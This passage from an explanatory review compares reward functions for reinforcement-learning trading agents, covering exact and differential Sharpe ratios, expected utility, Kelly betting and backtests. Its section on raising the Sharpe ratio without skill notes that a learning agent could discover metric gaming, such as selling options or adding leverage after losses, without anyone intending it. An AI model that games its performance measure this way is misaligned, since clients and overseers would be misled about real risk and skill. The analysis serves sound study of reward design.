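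Saffell contrasts trading with checkers and backgammon, where a program may find out only at the end whether it has won, but can learn by playing a very large number of games. Saffell argues that a trading program doesn't need to learn this way, because performance builds up gradually and the investor can measure it at every step. There is also only one history of the stock market to train on, so a trading agent can't get new episodes as easily as a backgammon program can.

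### Optimising the exact ratio

Researchers have found several ways to optimise a Sharpe ratio without the differential approximation. An early one comes from Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor (2012), in *Policy Gradients with Variance Related Risk Criteria*. They define the ratio as J/√V, where J is the expected total reward of an episode and V is the variance of that total. The algorithm runs an episode, then adjusts the policy's parameters in the direction

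[∇J − (J / 2V)∇V] / √V

where ∇J and ∇V are the directions in which J and V increase fastest. In other words, it looks for changes that raise the expected total without raising its variance too much.

The algorithm doesn't know J or V, and a single episode isn't enough to estimate a variance. Tamar and colleagues therefore keep running estimates of both, updating them quickly and the policy slowly. They prove that the closely related algorithm for maximising J under a limit on V converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve, though a very different policy might be better. They say that essentially the same proof covers the Sharpe ratio. They settled for a local optimum because Mannor and Tsitsiklis had shown that many problems of this kind are computationally intractable even when every probability is known. In their small portfolio test, with log returns as the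 reward, the Sharpe policy was so cautious that they suggested other risk measures might be better.

Ma and colleagues guarantee the best possible policy, but for a different variance and under stricter conditions. They use Dinkelbach's transform, a 1967 technique for maximising a ratio f/g when g is positive. It starts with a guess κ for the best ratio and finds the option with the largest f − κg. It then replaces κ with that option's ratio and repeats until κ stops changing.

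For example, suppose three policies have f and g values of (10, 5), (6, 2) and (2, 1), so their ratios f/g are 2, 3 and 2. At κ = 0, the first policy has the largest f − κg, so its ratio of 2 becomes the new κ. The values of f − κg are then 0, 2 and 0, so the method chooses the second policy and raises κ to 3. At κ = 3 it chooses the second policy again, and the search ends. The search never stops below the best ratio, because while κ is below that ratio, at least one policy has a positive f − κg, and any such policy has a ratio above κ.

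Ma and colleagues apply this to the squared Sharpe ratio, the squared mean divided by the variance. Each round then becomes a problem of balancing the mean square of the reward r against κ times its variance, where κ now stands for 1 plus the squared ratio. The variance still depends on the policy's own mean, so they replace that mean with a fixed number y. The reward for a single step becomes

r² − κ(r − y)²

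which depends only on the current state and action, so ordinary dynamic programming can handle it. The algorithm repeats this for different values of y until it has covered the whole range of possible means. This works because the average squared distance from a fixed number is smallest when that number is the true mean.

The proof rests on three assumptions. First, the rewards are already net of the risk-free rate. Second, policies with zero variance are assigned a large artificial variance, so the algorithm never divides by zero. Third, the highest Sharpe ratio is positive and larger in magnitude than any negative one, because otherwise squaring the ratios could rank a policy with a large negative ratio first.

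In a test with three states, three actions and 27 possible policies, κ rose from 0 to 8.9 and then to 99, the last of which corresponds to a Sharpe ratio of 9.9. The largest test had 100 states with 100 actions each, and the faster of the algorithm's two versions solved about 3,100 ordinary decision problems to find the best policy. That is efficient for a guaranteed optimum, but the algorithm needs the probability of every transition between states, which nobody knows for a real market. Ma and colleagues present their work as a foundation for methods that would learn from data instead.

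The most practical exact method is probably the one by Nägele, Olle and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*. It uses the same cancellation that makes log returns work. The reward at each step is the exact Sharpe ratio of the episode so far minus the exact ratio one step earlier, so the undiscounted rewards add up to the final ratio. For the trader who makes 1%, 2% and 3%, the rewards are 0, 3.0 and −0.55, which sum to 2.45. (The ratio is undefined after a single return, and this example counts it as zero.)

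To make the reward Markovian, Nägele and colleagues add three numbers to the state: the mean of the period returns so far, the mean of their squares, and the number of steps. The agent can then tell whether another 3% return would raise or lower its Sharpe ratio, and standard learning algorithms can train on the new rewards without modification. Nägele and colleagues prove that every policy has the same expected score in the original and converted problems, so the best policy is also the same.

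A small example in the paper shows why the extra memory matters. The agent's score is the lower of two rewards, and the first is +1 or −1 by chance. The agent then chooses between an alternative and a gamble that gives a reward of 1 nine times out of ten and −2 otherwise. The gamble is the better choice only after +1. An agent that remembers the first reward scores −0.15 on average, while an earlier method without that memory scores −0.5. In a portfolio test, the exact Sharpe reward did better than the differential one during training but not on later data.

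*Recursive Reward Aggregation* offers another way to compute the exact Sharpe ratio over a whole episode. It keeps the original per-step rewards, but the algorithm recursively updates their mean and variance instead of their sum.

### Variance of single steps or of the total

These methods all maximise what they call a Sharpe ratio, but they measure different risks. Two invented four-day strategies show how much the measures can differ. The steady strategy earns 2%, 0%, 2% and 0% in every episode. The coin-toss strategy has an equal chance of earning 2% on all four days or 0% on all four. The totals below are sums, without compounding.

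| Measure | Steady strategy | Coin-toss strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Average period return | 1% | 1% |
| Standard deviation of the four-day total | 0% | 4% |
| Standard deviation of single days, all episodes together | 1% | 1% |
| Standard deviation of single days within one episode | 1% | 0% |

Tamar and colleagues use the variance of total reward, which makes the coin-toss strategy the risky one. They chose it because the variance of single-step rewards does not reflect how those rewards follow one another. Ma and colleagues use the variance of single-step rewards around their long-run or discounted average. This is similar to the measure in the third row, on which the strategies tie. Ma and colleagues leave the Sharpe ratio of total reward to future work.

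Nägele and colleagues measure risk by the spread of period returns within each episode, which makes the steady strategy look riskier. The differential Sharpe ratio also uses single-period returns, but gives more weight to recent ones. Using period returns is closest to how analysts calculate a Sharpe ratio in practice, since they normally have only one history to measure. However, an agent trained this way on short episodes may never be penalised for a gamble that makes returns steadily good in one episode and steadily bad in the next.

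The wider literature on risk in reinforcement learning has the same split between total and per-step variance. *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient* (2025) traces the use of total variance to Tamar and colleagues, and per-step variance to Bisi and colleagues, who proposed it in *Risk-Averse Trust Region Optimization for Reward-Volatility Reduction* (2019). According to *Mean-Variance Policy Iteration for Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Bisi and colleagues argue that per-step variance captures short-term risk better and that minimising it usually leads to smoother results from step to step. Smoother results matter to an investor who may need to withdraw money at any time.

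Bisi and colleagues also prove that the variance of the discounted total is at most the per-step variance divided by (1 − γ)², which is 10,000 times the per-step variance when γ = 0.99. This limit is usually very loose. If daily rewards were uncorrelated, the total variance would be only about 50 times the per-step variance. The gap arises because the per-step measure ignores correlation between rewards over time, which distinguishes the two strategies in the table.

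*An Alternative to Variance* (2023) objects to the per-step measure because a fully predictable policy has no variance in its total reward, yet its per-step variance is above zero unless every step pays the same. Adding a constant to the reward at one step leaves the total just as certain but can change which policy a per-step method selects. For example, a bond's scheduled interest payment would count as risk if the reward recorded the cash on the day it arrived, even though the holder knew the date and amount in advance.

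## What preferences each reward gives the trader

Suppose a trading agent can choose between a sure gain of 100 dollars and a 50% chance of 250 dollars. An agent trained on dollar profits will take the gamble, because it pays 125 dollars on average. An agent trained on log returns will take the gamble if it already has 10,000 dollars, but the sure gain if it has only 100. The two agents can choose differently because each reward implies a different attitude to risk.

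### The axioms of expected utility

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out which preferences between gambles are consistent with maximising expected utility. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) explain their four conditions, or axioms, in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*:

- Completeness: for any two gambles, the trader prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: a trader who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
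- Independence: a trader who prefers A to B still does so when there is the same chance, in both cases, of getting some third gamble C instead.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

A trader whose preferences satisfy all four axioms acts as if they assigned a utility to every outcome and chose the gamble with the highest expected (average) utility. Conversely, anyone who maximises expected utility satisfies the axioms. Adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, changes no choices, so only the shape of the utility function matters. If utility rises in a straight line with wealth, the trader is risk neutral and cares only about the average outcome. If utility rises more slowly as wealth grows, the trader is risk averse.

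Finance adds the assumption that people prefer more money to less, which the axioms don't require and the Sharpe ratio can violate. Bowling and colleagues acknowledge the extensive evidence that human choices depart from the axioms, but reply that a person's goals are distinct from their behaviour in pursuing them.

### Summed profit and indifference to risk

Undiscounted dollar profits add up to the change in wealth, so the utility function is a straight line and the agent is risk neutral.

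A gamble that the economist Paul Samuelson devised in 1971, described in a teaching note from Fight Finance, shows how extreme risk neutrality can be. For every dollar staked, the gamble pays 2.70 dollars or 0.30 dollars with equal probability, so the average payout is 1.50 dollars. A risk-neutral agent stakes everything it has in every round. Starting with 10,000 dollars, its expected wealth after 100 rounds is about 4 × 10²¹ dollars. But the median result, with 50 wins and 50 losses, is 27 cents, and the agent has only an 18% chance of making a profit.

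An agent rewarded with the period return, like Théate and Ernst's, would make the same choice, because the expected period return is +50% in every round. Its total reward is even more misleading. In the median case, 50 gains of 170% and 50 losses of 70% sum to +5,000%, even though the agent has lost nearly all its money. Summing dollar profits would show the loss. The sum of period returns is a reasonable guide to wealth only when each return is small.

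### Log returns and the Kelly criterion

When the reward is the log return and γ is 1, the agent maximises the expected logarithm of its final wealth. An agent with 10,000 dollars is then indifferent between keeping its money and taking a gamble that is equally likely to leave it with 20,000 or 5,000 dollars, although the gamble would leave it with 12,500 dollars on average. It would refuse to stake all its wealth on Samuelson's gamble. If it could choose the amount, it would stake 42% each round, and its median wealth would grow by about 10% per round.

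The best-known argument for this policy is in Kelly's *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956). Kelly imagined a gambler who receives baseball results over a private wire before anyone else, but with some errors, and can bet on them at even odds. Suppose the wire is right 60% of the time. Betting everything on each game maximises expected wealth, which after ten bets is 6.2 times the starting amount, but the gambler has a 99.4% chance of being broke by then. Kelly's rule for even odds is to bet the probability of winning minus the probability of losing, here 20% of current wealth. Wealth then grows by about 2% per bet in the long run. Kelly showed that in an endless game, a gambler who follows this rule will, with probability 1, eventually get ahead of anyone who bets a different fixed fraction and stay ahead.

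Kelly wrote that he used the logarithm because logarithms add up over repeated bets, so the law of large numbers applies to them, and not because of how the gambler values money. If the gambler could bet only one dollar a week and could not reinvest the winnings, Kelly would advise maximising expected profit. Moody and Saffell likewise give separate profit formulas for fixed and reinvested stakes.

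### Samuelson's objection and the reply

In *The "Fallacy" of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (1971, reprinted in a 2011 collection), Samuelson accepted that Kelly's strategy is virtually certain to end with more money over a long sequence. But he pointed out that people were wrong to infer from this that the strategy maximises expected utility, or even comes close, for an investor whose utility isn't logarithmic. His counterexample was power utilities, such as the square root of wealth.

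The table gives the share of wealth that each kind of investor should bet on tips from Kelly's wire, which are right 60% of the time. Each investor's share is the same whether one bet remains or a thousand, so a longer horizon does not reduce the disagreement between them.

| Utility of final wealth w | Share of wealth to bet | Win rate at which Kelly's rule gives the same bet |
|---|---|---|
| w (risk neutral) | 100% | 100% |
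| √w | 38% | 69% |
| log w | 20% | 60% |
| −1/w | 10% | 55% |

The last column illustrates a result from Eden, Larry Samuelson and Steiner (2025), in *The Importance of Unlikely Events*. They show that over a long horizon an investor with power utility makes the same choices as a Kelly investor who expects wins and losses in different proportions from the true ones. The square-root investor bets as if 69% of the tips will be right. A run with that many correct tips becomes less likely as the number of bets grows, but it would bring so much wealth that it dominates the investor's expected utility. For the more cautious investor with utility −1/w, unlucky runs dominate instead. They take no position on whether an investor should care so much about such improbable events.

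Ziemba (2016), a long-standing supporter of Kelly betting, agrees in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections* that the strategy maximises expected utility only for logarithmic utility, and that it can lose a lot of money over any finite period. To illustrate the danger, he simulated a sequence of 700 bets 1,000 times, starting each run with 1,000 dollars. Each bet had an average profit of 14% of the stake. Kelly betting ended ahead in 87% of runs and multiplied the money more than a hundredfold in 16.6%, but the worst run ended with only 18 dollars. Betting half as much ended ahead in 95.4% of runs and left 145 dollars in the worst, but only one run gained a hundredfold.

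A narrower claim for Kelly still holds, which Ziemba takes from Harry Markowitz, the founder of portfolio theory. With probability 1, there comes a time after which the Kelly investor stays ahead forever, so it is fair to say that the strategy "does better in the long run". Markowitz added that this doesn't mean an investor with a finite life and upcoming expenses should use the strategy.

Others defend the logarithm without appealing to the investor's preferences. *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* interprets expected log wealth as the growth rate that a single investor experiences over time when gains and losses compound. There is some evidence that people behave accordingly. In the experiment in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, participants' choices roughly fitted logarithmic utility when outcomes multiplied their wealth and linear utility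 when outcomes added to it.

None of this answers Samuelson's point about individual investors. Long-run growth is a sensible default for a fund that reinvests everything and has no set payout date. A saver who needs the money in ten years may reasonably accept lower growth for a smaller chance of a large loss, and the log return does not allow for that preference.

### What the discount factor adds

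When the reward is the sum of dollar profits, a discount factor (γ) below 1 makes the agent impatient but leaves it indifferent to risk. At γ = 0.99 per trading day, the agent is as impatient as a person willing to borrow at more than 1,100% interest a year. A rate of 5% would correspond to a γ of about 0.9998. Designers probably choose values like 0.99 because they make learning easier, but the agent still acts on the impatience these values imply.

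Ma and colleagues mention another interpretation of discounting, as a constant chance that the process ends after each step. Under this interpretation, a trader with a γ of 0.99 has a 1% chance each day of having to stop and expects to trade for about 100 days. This might suit a trader whose employer could close the account at any time.

Bowling and colleagues express discounting as a fifth axiom. Under this axiom, if a trader prefers one future to another, putting the same event before both multiplies the strength of that preference by γ and leaves it otherwise unchanged. At γ = 1 the strength stays the same, so the trader doesn't mind which of two futures is delayed, even if one is much better. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when some Markovian reward represents them, provided that γ may depend on what has just happened. They credit Silviu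 Pitis with the argument that a single fixed γ cannot capture every preference one might consider rational.

### Why a Sharpe maximiser can prefer less money

If the risk-free rate is zero, an investment that returns 1% or 3% with equal probability has an average return of 2% and a standard deviation of 1%, so its Sharpe ratio is 2. Raising the better outcome from 3% to 30% increases the average to 15.5%, but it also increases the standard deviation to 14.5%, so the Sharpe ratio falls to about 1.07. A trader that maximises the Sharpe ratio would therefore choose the original investment, although anyone who prefers more money to less would choose the improved one, which is never worse and is much better half the time.

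An investor can therefore sometimes raise the ratio by discarding part of the return. *Monotone Sharpe ratios and related measures of investment performance* (2018) proposes scoring each investment by the highest Sharpe ratio it could have after the investor discards any part of its return. This measure never penalises a larger gain, but it can't distinguish between the two investments in the example, because discarding everything above 1% turns either one into a certain profit, with no limit on its score.

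*The Hansen ratio in mean–variance portfolio theory* (2020) finds the same defect in a closely related ratio and connects it to quadratic utility, which rises with wealth up to a "bliss point" and then falls. The fix is, in effect, to set aside any gains that would take the investor past that point.

A Sharpe maximiser also violates the independence axiom, so its choices don't maximise the expected value of any utility function. Investment A returns 1% or 3%, and investment B returns 10% or 30%, with equal probability in each case. Both have a Sharpe ratio of 2, so a Sharpe maximiser is indifferent between them. An expected-utility maximiser who was indifferent between A and B would also be happy to let a coin toss choose between them. But the coin toss has an average return of 11% and a standard deviation of about 11.5%, which gives a Sharpe ratio of only 0.96, so a Sharpe maximiser would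 prefer either investment to the toss.

This second argument applies to a ratio calculated over all the outcomes that might occur. Nägele and colleagues instead calculate a separate ratio for each episode and maximise its expected value. Their agent satisfies the four axioms, because each episode's ratio acts as the utility of that episode. The agent still prefers an episode with returns of 1% and 3% to one with returns of 1% and 30%.

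The differential Sharpe ratio also has a bliss point. For given running averages A and B, the reward is a quadratic function of the latest period return R, and when A is positive it peaks at R = B/A. With the values used earlier to illustrate it (A = 0.001 and B = 0.0002), the peak is at a gain of 20%, which earns a reward of about 7.1. A gain of 30% earns 5.3, and a gain of 40% earns −0.04, the same as no gain. Diversified stock portfolios almost never gain 20% in a day, but the peak depends on recent volatility. In the calmer market considered earlier, where B was 0.00005, it is at 5%, which an agent that trades cryptocurrencies or uses borrowed money could exceed.

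When A is negative, the curve bends the other way and the agent prefers risk. With A at −0.001 and B still at 0.0002, a day with no gain or loss earns a reward of 0.036, while an even chance of gaining or losing 1% earns 0.053 on average. An agent with a losing record therefore gets a higher expected reward for gambling even when the gamble has no expected profit, which few clients would want from a fund manager.

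### Rewards that depend on past luck

Penalizing the variance of the total reward makes the best action depend on what has already happened. Bowling and colleagues describe a two-step problem in which an agent first receives 0 or 1 by chance, then chooses to receive 0 or 1. Suppose its objective is the mean of the total minus three times the variance.

If the agent always chooses 1, its total is 1 or 2 with equal probability. The mean is 1.5 and the variance 0.25, so the score is 0.75. If it instead chooses 1 after an unlucky start and 0 after a lucky one, its total is always 1 and its score is 1.0. The best plan is therefore to refuse a sure gain after good luck. But once the lucky start has happened, no uncertainty remains and taking the 1 would only add to the total, so an agent that reconsidered at that point would abandon the plan.

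An agent must take the first reward into account to follow this plan. A Markovian reward always has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, so if the state doesn't include the first reward, an agent can't learn the plan from any Markovian reward.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove a more general limit. If two Markovian rewards have the same discount factor, of at least 0.5, and rank all conceivable sequences of states and actions in the same order, then the total of one is a positive multiple of the total of the other, plus a constant. A designer therefore can't make an agent risk averse about the total of one Markovian reward by replacing that reward with another Markovian one. The theorem rules out exponential, power, logarithmic and quadratic utilities of the summed reward, which include the standard ways of modelling risk aversion.

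At first sight, log returns contradict the theorem. Summed log returns put final wealth in the same order as summed profits do, yet the totals are not multiples of each other. The explanation is that the theorem covers every sequence one could write down, including impossible ones. If portfolio value is part of the state, a sequence in which the agent earns 100 dollars while its portfolio stays the same cannot occur. The designer can then use the reward

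u(new wealth) − u(old wealth)

for any utility function u. With γ = 1, these rewards add up to the utility of final wealth minus a constant, and the log return is the case where u is the logarithm.

Skalse and Abate acknowledge that considering only possible sequences can allow other utilities, but object that the designer would then need detailed knowledge of the environment and that the reward might not work in a different one. This is a serious problem for a robot in an unfamiliar building, but much less so for a trading program, which always knows the value of its own portfolio.

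Skalse and Abate require that a reward rank all policies correctly, not only pick out the best one. If only the best policy mattered, then for any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, some Markovian reward would make it optimal. They choose the stricter standard because training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, as is certainly true of markets, so the reward has to rank imperfect policies too.

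Bowling and colleagues reply that the variance penalty in the two-step problem violates their fifth axiom, and that adding the missing information to the state fixes this. If the state records the first reward, the designer can reward the agent for finishing with a total of 1. Nägele and colleagues' additions to the state work the same way.

A variance penalty also breaks the independence axiom, and memory does not fix this. Under the same objective, a certain total of 1 scores higher than an even chance of 1 or 2. If both options are changed to include a 50% chance of getting 10 instead, the second scores about −49 and the first about −55, so the preference reverses. A reward that depends on the full history can give each history any value, but maximising the average of those values always satisfies independence. For any one market, a designer may find a reward whose best policy also minimises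 the penalty, as Ma and colleagues do by searching over fixed values for the mean, but that reward may not work in another market.

Limits on acceptable behaviour raise a similar problem. A fund might want the highest expected profit among policies that keep expected trading costs below a set amount. Skalse and Abate show that no single Markovian reward ranks policies this way, except in special cases. A single reward can combine several objectives only as a fixed weighted sum, such as the general formula in Hoque and colleagues' review. Bowling and colleagues find that goals with limits of this kind can violate both independence and continuity, so the difficulty is not specific to one type of algorithm.

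### When the Sharpe ratio ranks investments well

None of the examples above resembles an ordinary stock portfolio, and the Sharpe ratio works much better when returns are close to normally distributed. The mean and standard deviation then describe the whole distribution, so the investor has nothing else to consider. A normal distribution also rules out cases in which the gain in one outcome increases while everything else stays the same.

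Choosing portfolios by Sharpe ratio also assumes that investors can use leverage, which means investing borrowed money. Suppose portfolio X has an average return of 6% above the risk-free rate and a standard deviation of 10%, while portfolio Y has 8% and 20%. X has the higher Sharpe ratio, 0.6 against 0.4, but a bold investor might prefer Y for its higher return. If that investor can borrow at the risk-free rate, doubling the investment in X gives an average excess return of 12% with a standard deviation of 20%, the same as Y's. A cautious investor can put half the money in X and the rest in a safe asset. Both do better with X than with Y, so a manager can choose the portfolio without knowing either client's attitude to risk.

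In *Expected Utility Maximization and the Optimal Portfolio of Risky Assets*, Whelan (2026) extends this defence beyond normally distributed returns. He replaces a general risk-averse utility function with a second-order approximation, which keeps only the terms in the return and its square. The best portfolio is then an exact multiple of the one with the highest Sharpe ratio. The approximation is good when returns are small compared with wealth. It leaves out the third-order term, which captures whether large losses are more common than large gains.

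An agent that spreads its money over many large stocks probably comes fairly close to meeting these conditions. Théate and Ernst's agent, which is always fully invested or short in a single stock, cannot adjust its leverage, so a higher Sharpe ratio may come with less or more risk than the client wants. Even an agent that can adjust its leverage cannot learn from the Sharpe ratio how much to use, because doubling every excess return doubles both the average and the standard deviation, and the ratio stays the same. The designer has to set the level of risk separately.

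### Raising the Sharpe ratio without skill

The defence fails when a trader can change the shape of the distribution. Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2002) first show in *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios* that the ratio can badly underrate skill. They simulated an analyst who knew in advance which firms in an industry would do best over the next year. Each year from 1981 to 1999, the analyst bought the better half of the firms and sold the worse half short. The strategy never had a losing year, and its average annual return in a typical industry was about 64%. But because the size of the gains varied, the Sharpe ratio in half of the industries was at most slightly above 3. Spreading the money equally across all industries raised it to only 4.26.

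This suggests that a trader can easily raise the ratio by using options to sell its largest gains. A call option gives its buyer the right to buy a stock at a fixed price, and a put option gives the right to sell at a fixed price. The seller collects a fee and bears the cost if the buyer uses the option. Goetzmann and colleagues found that the best fixed strategy for raising the Sharpe ratio is to sell calls and puts, in unequal amounts, that pay out only after large price movements. Selling the calls gives up the largest gains, while selling the puts earns a steady income in exchange for an occasional very large loss. The trader doesn't need to be able to predict prices to do either.

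In practice, the Sharpe ratio is very vulnerable to rare, large losses that are missing from the record. Suppose a strategy has a 99% chance of gaining 1% each month and a 1% chance of losing 99%. Its expected profit is zero, but about 55% of five-year records would contain no crash and show a steady gain of 1% a month. Because the returns in those records don't vary, the measured Sharpe ratio would have no upper limit. An agent trained on such a record could not learn about the crash.

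The Art Institute of Chicago lost nearly 43 million dollars in a similar case. According to a *Wall Street Journal* account that Goetzmann and colleagues cite, Integral Investment Management, a Dallas hedge fund, boasted in 1998 of having the highest Sharpe ratio in the industry. Part of its success seems to have come from selling puts on US stock indices. Museum officials recalled a promise of 1% to 2% a month in flat or rising markets, with losses only if the underlying stocks fell by more than 30%.

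A trader can also raise the expected Sharpe ratio without options, by taking more leverage after a period of poor performance. The running averages that make a Sharpe reward Markovian also let a reinforcement-learning agent detect when its record is poor, so it could learn this strategy without anyone intending it.

The economists' later paper, *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures* (2007), found that gaming can substantially affect popular measures even when transaction costs are high. An earlier version explains that anyone judged by a measure has an incentive to game it.

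The proposed alternative resembles the average of a power utility function over the history of returns. The utility −1/w, for example, gives a month with a 1% gain a score of −1/1.01, or about −0.99, and a month with no change a score of −1. The investment that returns 1% or 30% scores higher than the one that returns 1% or 3%, as it should. The strategy with the rare 99% loss has an expected score of −1.98, about the same as a certain loss of half the money every month.

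*Manipulation-Proof Performance Measure and the Cost of Tail Risk* confirms that the measure penalises the risk of extreme losses, which variance largely misses. Researchers have also used the measure to look for suspicious records. In *Comparison of Manipulation-proof Measures on Hungarian Data*, Rácz describes Brown and colleagues' "doubt ratio", which is used to find signs of manipulation from the risk aversion that a fund's returns imply.

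No measure can penalise a crash that is missing from the data, so a five-year record without one would still score slightly better than cash. But the score would be finite, equal to that of a steady 1% monthly gain. This kind of average is also easy to use as a reward, because each period's return contributes its own term and the agent doesn't need running averages. The designer does have to choose how risk averse the power function should be.

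## Backtests that compare rewards

A fair comparison of two rewards keeps the algorithm, prices, inputs and trading costs the same and changes only the reward. Few studies come close to this, and the results of those few conflict on whether a Sharpe-based reward works better than plain profit.

### Differential Sharpe against profit

The earliest comparison is in *Performance Functions and Reinforcement Learning for Trading Systems and Portfolios* (Moody, Wu, Liao and Saffell, 1998). According to Saffell, it found that training on the differential Sharpe ratio gave more consistent results than training on profit, and that both did better than systems that traded on price forecasts. Sood and colleagues cite later work with the same finding as a reason for choosing the differential Sharpe ratio, though more consistent results aren't necessarily more profitable.

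Much of this group's evidence comes from artificial prices. Saffell's are random walks with short-lived trends and a lot of noise. A very small network took the last eight price changes as input, was trained on the first 1,000 steps and then traded for 9,000 more. Over 100 trials, with trading costs of 0.2%, 0.5% and 1%, the Sharpe ratio was always positive, and the agents traded less as costs rose. This shows that the method can respond to costs and can find a trend when the designers have built one into the prices.

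Saffell also compared two risk-adjusted rewards on artificial prices, one based on the Sharpe ratio and the other on the downside deviation ratio, which, like the Sortino ratio, counts only losses as risk. He trained 100 systems on each reward, from ten random starting points on each of ten price series. On average, each group scored higher than the other on the measure it was trained on. The worst drawdowns in the downside group were about half as large as those in the Sharpe group.

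One episode in the thesis suggests why. While a system trained on the Sharpe ratio was recovering from a severe loss, its large gains kept raising the standard deviation, so the reward penalised the recovery. The downside deviation rose only when the losses got worse.

The group's best-known result uses real prices, but it compares algorithms, not rewards. Moody and Saffell traded the S&P 500 stock index against three-month US Treasury bills from 1970 to 1994, deciding once a month and paying 0.5% per trade. They retrained the agents each year on the previous 20 years of data. Each algorithm's positions came from a majority vote of its agents, with 30 for recurrent reinforcement learning and ten for Q-learning.

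| Strategy, 1970–1994 | Annual Sharpe ratio | Total profit |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent reinforcement learning | 0.83 | 5,860% |
| Q-learning | 0.63 | 3,359% |
| Buying and holding the index | 0.34 | 1,348% |

The training objective was the differential Sharpe ratio, and no agent was trained on profit. The Q-learning agents traded much more often, and their networks had 1,052 adjustable parameters, compared with 17 for the simpler policy. The table is therefore evidence that a simple policy can do better than a complicated one, but it doesn't show how much the Sharpe reward contributed.

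*Less is more* (Steinmeister, 2019) supplied the missing comparison between rewards. The agents again traded the S&P 500 against Treasury bills once a month at a cost of 0.5%, and each used a single artificial neuron. Steinmeister trained 30 agents on the period return, 30 on the differential Sharpe ratio and 30 on a differential version of the downside deviation ratio. The data covered about 66 years, with 240 months for training, the next 200 for choosing settings and the last 330 for testing.

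The agents trained on returns were the most consistent, although Steinmeister had expected the risk-adjusted rewards to produce steadier strategies. The return-trained agents ended the validation period with the most money, did best on average in the test period, and had smaller maximum drawdowns. The agents trained on the downside deviation ratio split into two groups, one that did very well and one that did poorly.

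This contradicts the 1998 finding, although the comparison isn't entirely even. The return agents made 500 passes through the training data and the differential Sharpe agents only 100, because those settings had looked most promising in validation. Steinmeister attributes part of the return agents' advantage to less frequent trading. The Sharpe reward's short memory may also matter. With the chosen decay rate of 0.08, a monthly return loses 63% of its weight within a year, so the running averages rest on little more than a year of monthly data. Averages over such a short period vary a lot by chance, which adds noise to the reward.

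### When a risk-adjusted reward lowers the Sharpe ratio

Bertašius (2025), in *The use of Reinforcement Learning in Algorithmic Trading*, tested a wider range of rewards on the euro-US dollar exchange rate. The data ran from January 2022 to May 2025 in 15-minute steps. Bertašius used the first 70% for training and the rest, about a year, for evaluation. Every agent used the same deep Q-network, trained for 50 episodes from each of five random seeds (starting points for the random numbers used in training).

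The rewards fell into five types, and for each type the thesis gives detailed results for one version:

- Profit: the change in account value.
- Multi-objective: profit minus weighted penalties for risk, trading costs and drawdown.
- Self-rewarding: the higher of an expert's score for the trade and a neural network's prediction of that score.
- Sortino-adjusted: a ratio of return to downside risk over the last 100 steps.
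- Imitation: the agent's profit minus the profit of an oracle that knows the trend.

The table gives averages over the five seeds, with the standard deviation across seeds after the ± sign. Drawdowns are percentages of the starting capital.

| Reward | Sharpe ratio | Gain | Maximum drawdown | Trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | 1.14 ± 0.17 | 9.3% | 7.6% | 186 |
| Multi-objective | 0.96 ± 0.28 | 6.6% | 4.0% | 959 |
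| Self-rewarding | 0.77 ± 0.23 | 6.3% | 8.6% | 353 |
| Sortino-adjusted | 0.30 ± 0.04 | 2.2% | 10.0% | 273 |
| Imitation | −0.34 ± 0.12 | −3.1% | 11.5% | 53 |

The Sortino-adjusted reward did worse than the profit reward on both the Sharpe ratio and drawdown, the two risk measures one might expect it to improve. Bertašius also trained agents on a Sharpe-adjusted reward but gives no table of results for them.

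The reward's 25-hour sliding window may explain much of this. Most of each reward depends on earlier trades, and the agent couldn't separate their effect from that of its latest decision because its inputs didn't include its own recent returns. This is a good reason to avoid that version of the reward, but much weaker evidence about risk-adjusted rewards in general.

The imitation result is more surprising because, in principle, the best policy for this reward is the same as for profit. The oracle's profit doesn't depend on what the agent does, so subtracting it lowers every policy's score by the same amount. Yet one agent ended with a Sharpe ratio of 1.14 and the other with −0.34. Two rewards can therefore produce very different results entirely because one is easier to learn from.

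The thesis describes a simulator with commissions and a gap between buying and selling prices, but lists the exclusion of transaction costs as a limitation. Costs could easily change the ranking. If each trade used the whole account and cost 0.01%, the multi-objective agent's 959 trades would cost about 9.6% of the capital, more than its gain, while the profit agent's 186 trades would cost 1.9%. The discussion also incorrectly attributes the smallest drawdown to the profit agent, although the multi-objective agent's was about half as large.

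Giorgio Lucarelli and Matteo Borrotti found the reverse when they traded bitcoin with two other versions of the deep Q-network. Over almost four years of data, a system with a reward based on the Sharpe ratio made more money than all the others, including those trained on profit. That reward sorted Sharpe ratios into ranges, which probably helps more with bitcoin than with the euro because bitcoin has more extreme price changes.

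### The Sharpe ratio as a way to rescale rewards

*Risk-Averse Policies for Natural Gas Futures Trading Using Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Hêche, Barakat and colleagues, 2025) proposes an explanation for why a Sharpe reward can help even when it doesn't make an agent cautious. The researchers backtested agents on Dutch natural gas futures, using data from 2017 to 2022, which included the pandemic and the war in Ukraine. They ran four tests of 90 calendar days each, with no transaction costs. An agent could buy or sell up to three contracts a day and hold at most ten, long or short.

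Their first agents learned from profit and performed poorly. Standardising the profits, by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, didn't help much. The first promising results came with a reward based on the Sharpe ratio:

position × next price change ÷ standard deviation of the last ten price changes

The paper gives no figures for the failed attempts, so the size of the improvement is unknown. With the new reward, an ordinary deep Q-network made an average profit of 664 per test. A forecasting model called Extra-Trees, which predicts only whether the price will rise or fall, made 373.

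The agents did not become cautious, however. Hêche and colleagues called a day risky if the agent held at least seven contracts while the market was unusually volatile. For the forecasting model, which ignored volatility in training, 40% of the days they counted were risky. The share was higher, up to 61%, for six of the seven reinforcement-learning agents that maximised their expected reward.

The formula uses the standard deviation of the market price, not of the agent's own profits, so doubling the position doubles the reward regardless of volatility. Unlike a true Sharpe ratio, this reward doesn't penalise erratic profits, and it is closer to the volatility-scaled profit that Zhang, Zohren and Roberts used for futures.

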